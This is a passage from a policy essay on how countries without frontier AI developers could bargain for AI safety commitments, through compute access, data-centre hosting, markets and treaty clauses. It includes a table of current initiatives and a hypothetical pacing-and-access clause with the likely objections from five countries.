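A government can also exchange access for safety commitments within its own country. Abungu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that anyone who wants to train a large model on a state-funded supercomputer, such as India's AIRAWAT, should have to report the training and pause it if the model shows dangerous abilities. The EU already attaches conditions to the use of its supercomputers. According to Singh and colleagues, India planned to have 100,000 publicly supported AI chips by the end of 2026, so it could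 write such a condition into its contracts without a treaty. This would also partly answer the objection that wider access to computing power makes misuse easier.

Development lenders could do something similar. Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, told the New Delhi panel that poorer countries should build in safety from the start, and described exercises with large technology companies in which they learn to defend against AI attacks. His view is hard to reconcile with the advice of the Bank's chief economist to leave catastrophic risk to rich countries. If Kim's view prevailed, the Bank could include the cost of testing in any loan for a public AI system.

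The table separates what exists from what is still a plan.

| Attempt | Money, staff or results | Still a plan, or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| International testing network | Government staff and published guidance | Whether Kenya can run its own tests |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Staff of existing organisations | Budget; results of the first five projects |
| AI Safety Commons | A working group's proposal | Everything else, as of April 2026 |
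| African safety institute | A researchers' proposal | Host, budget and powers |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | A regional body, set up in 2025 | Lasting funds and enforcement |
| UN Panel's advice | A published brief by 40 experts | Who pays for local testing |
| Kenya and Anthropic | A signed declaration | Whether either side has firm duties |
| Kenya and France | €1.9 million for language models | Whether any safety duty comes with it |
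| Kenya, Britain, Australia and others | Talks | The text |

### What countries without frontier developers can use

A government with no frontier developer needs something to offer or withhold to bargain effectively. Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that India, Singapore and others have more influence than people assume. Companies might train models in these countries' data centres, hire their workers to rate model answers, or release open models that local developers then make more dangerous. Developing countries can also act together when governments write international rules.

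Data centre sites are, in theory, the strongest of these levers. A host government can inspect a building, demand reports of large training runs and fine a company that hides one. In 2023 the paper considered a 10-megawatt data centre big enough for frontier training. Frontier training now needs far more power, but the data centres planned in India have grown too. Singh and colleagues list a one-gigawatt centre that Tata Consultancy Services plans with OpenAI, and a $15 billion Google project.

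So far India has mostly used its sites to attract companies. It offers cloud providers a long tax holiday, and several states add cheap land and electricity. Developers can build a data centre in India without a comprehensive environmental assessment. A government that requires so little scrutiny of water use is unlikely to regulate training runs strictly, especially if the company could build in Malaysia instead. Shared minimum rules across several host countries would reduce that risk. India may also have more bargaining power than the competition for foreign investors suggests. Two Indian groups, Reliance and Adani, together pledged $210 billion around the time of the summit, and their data centres would be much harder to move abroad than a foreign company's plans.

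Labour gives Global South countries less leverage, because companies that use low-paid workers in Kenya, Uganda and India to label data can easily find others. Abungu and colleagues mention a study for which OpenAI hired 40 labellers through two international platforms, and an Anthropic study that used workers in the United States. If Kenya alone imposed safety conditions on this work, it would probably lose the jobs without changing any model. Rare specialists would be harder to replace, but many can emigrate.

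South Africa and DR Congo brought up their minerals at the UN, but not to ask for safety rules. Cobalt would also give poor leverage over AI companies because most of it goes into batteries. Withholding it would hurt carmakers and Chinese refiners long before it affected an AI laboratory.

Governments have had more success using access to their markets as leverage. Brazil made Meta change how it used Brazilians' posts for training, and India requires platforms to label AI-generated content. Both cases show that a foreign company will accept rules to keep a large market. Neither concerned frontier testing, but governments could use the same leverage to require it. A bloc of smaller countries might have similar leverage if its members agreed to buy only models that had passed certain tests. Public procurement is the easiest place to begin, because a ministry can change its own contracts without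 a new law.

One essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues proposes that India gain further leverage in negotiations by becoming an important supplier of parts for AI hardware, through work such as packaging and testing processors. The essay recommends this work partly because it is less demanding than making the most advanced chips. But that also makes it easier for another country to take over, so India would earn income from it sooner than it would gain influence.

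Votes have produced texts such as the UN Environment Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI, an effort led by Kenya according to *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026). (Orwongo also credits Kenya with leading the Global Digital Compact talks alongside Sweden, but that was Zambia.) Abungu and colleagues use medicine to show what votes can do at their best. A 1994 trade agreement required countries to protect patents for at least 20 years. In 2001, as HIV spread, African governments and 17 other developing countries asked for an interpretation of the agreement that put public health first. That November, trade ministers meeting in Doha confirmed that a government could allow a patented drug to be produced without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without factories import drugs made this way.

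Developing countries had a strong position in those talks because Indian factories could copy the drugs. With a closed AI model, a government can declare a right to use it but cannot run it without the weights. Votes can therefore win developing countries better wording on AI, but AI companies have much less reason than drug companies did to fear the consequences of refusing access.

### A clause that supports pacing and guarantees access

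Suppose diplomats tried to meet Pakistan's condition that pacing must not become gatekeeping. In plain words, their clause might read:

1. No company in any member country may train or release a model above an agreed level of dangerous capability until independent testers confirm that its safeguards work.
2. While the limit applies, suppliers must offer models below it to all members on equal terms. They may refuse a customer only for a specific safety reason, given in writing, and the customer can appeal.
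3. Countries that are home to the largest developers pay a fixed sum each year for computing power and testing in developing countries. If they miss a payment, developing countries may suspend their own duties.
4. A council, with half its seats for developing countries and no vetoes, sets the limit and hears appeals.

Judging by what their governments have said and done elsewhere, five countries could each find something to reject.

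**Pakistan** gets most of what it asked for, but the second point guarantees access to models but not to chips. Pakistan might also expect suppliers to find a "specific safety reason" for refusing a nuclear-armed state. Unless the limit covered armed forces, India could develop military AI without restriction.

Nigeria could object to the limit itself. The clause protects access to today's tools, but a government that expects rapid growth from AI wants the better and cheaper tools that would come later.

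India would have to let outsiders examine its largest models. It would also ask what happens to models already above the limit. If American companies could keep using such models, the clause would repeat the part of the nuclear bargain that India rejected.

**The United States** has rejected global governance of AI, and it would have no veto under this arrangement. Its companies would lose their lead and have to sell to rivals on equal terms. The country would also pay much of the cost.

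**China** would resist inspections of its laboratories and might refuse to pay as a rich country, since it calls itself a developing one. It could also complain that American chip controls would continue. The World Internet Conference's 2025 report, by a programme with many Chinese experts, accused some countries of using export controls for strategic advantage. Chinese diplomats have said similar things about monopolies, though the report isn't an official Chinese position.

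Beijing may find testing easier to accept than the rest of the clause. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report from the same programme, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting thresholds in advance where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for evaluation tools that more countries can use. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, so a council that relied on members to report breaches would miss many of them.

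Redrafting to solve some of these problems would make others worse. Adding chips to the second point would please Pakistan and China but lose US support. Vetoes might bring in the United States and China, but India would see the result as another treaty with two classes of members. More governments would sign a version that dropped the limit and kept the written refusals, the appeals and the fund, but it would no longer slow anything down.

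The objections also don't carry equal weight. The United States and China have most of the computing power for AI, so pacing would still be possible if Nigeria refused, but not if the United States did. Developing countries could make the limit more legitimate and refuse to host companies trying to escape it. Their penalty for a missed payment is to stop turning those companies away, which would allow the training runs that the clause was meant to prevent. US finance officials might reasonably doubt that they would follow through.
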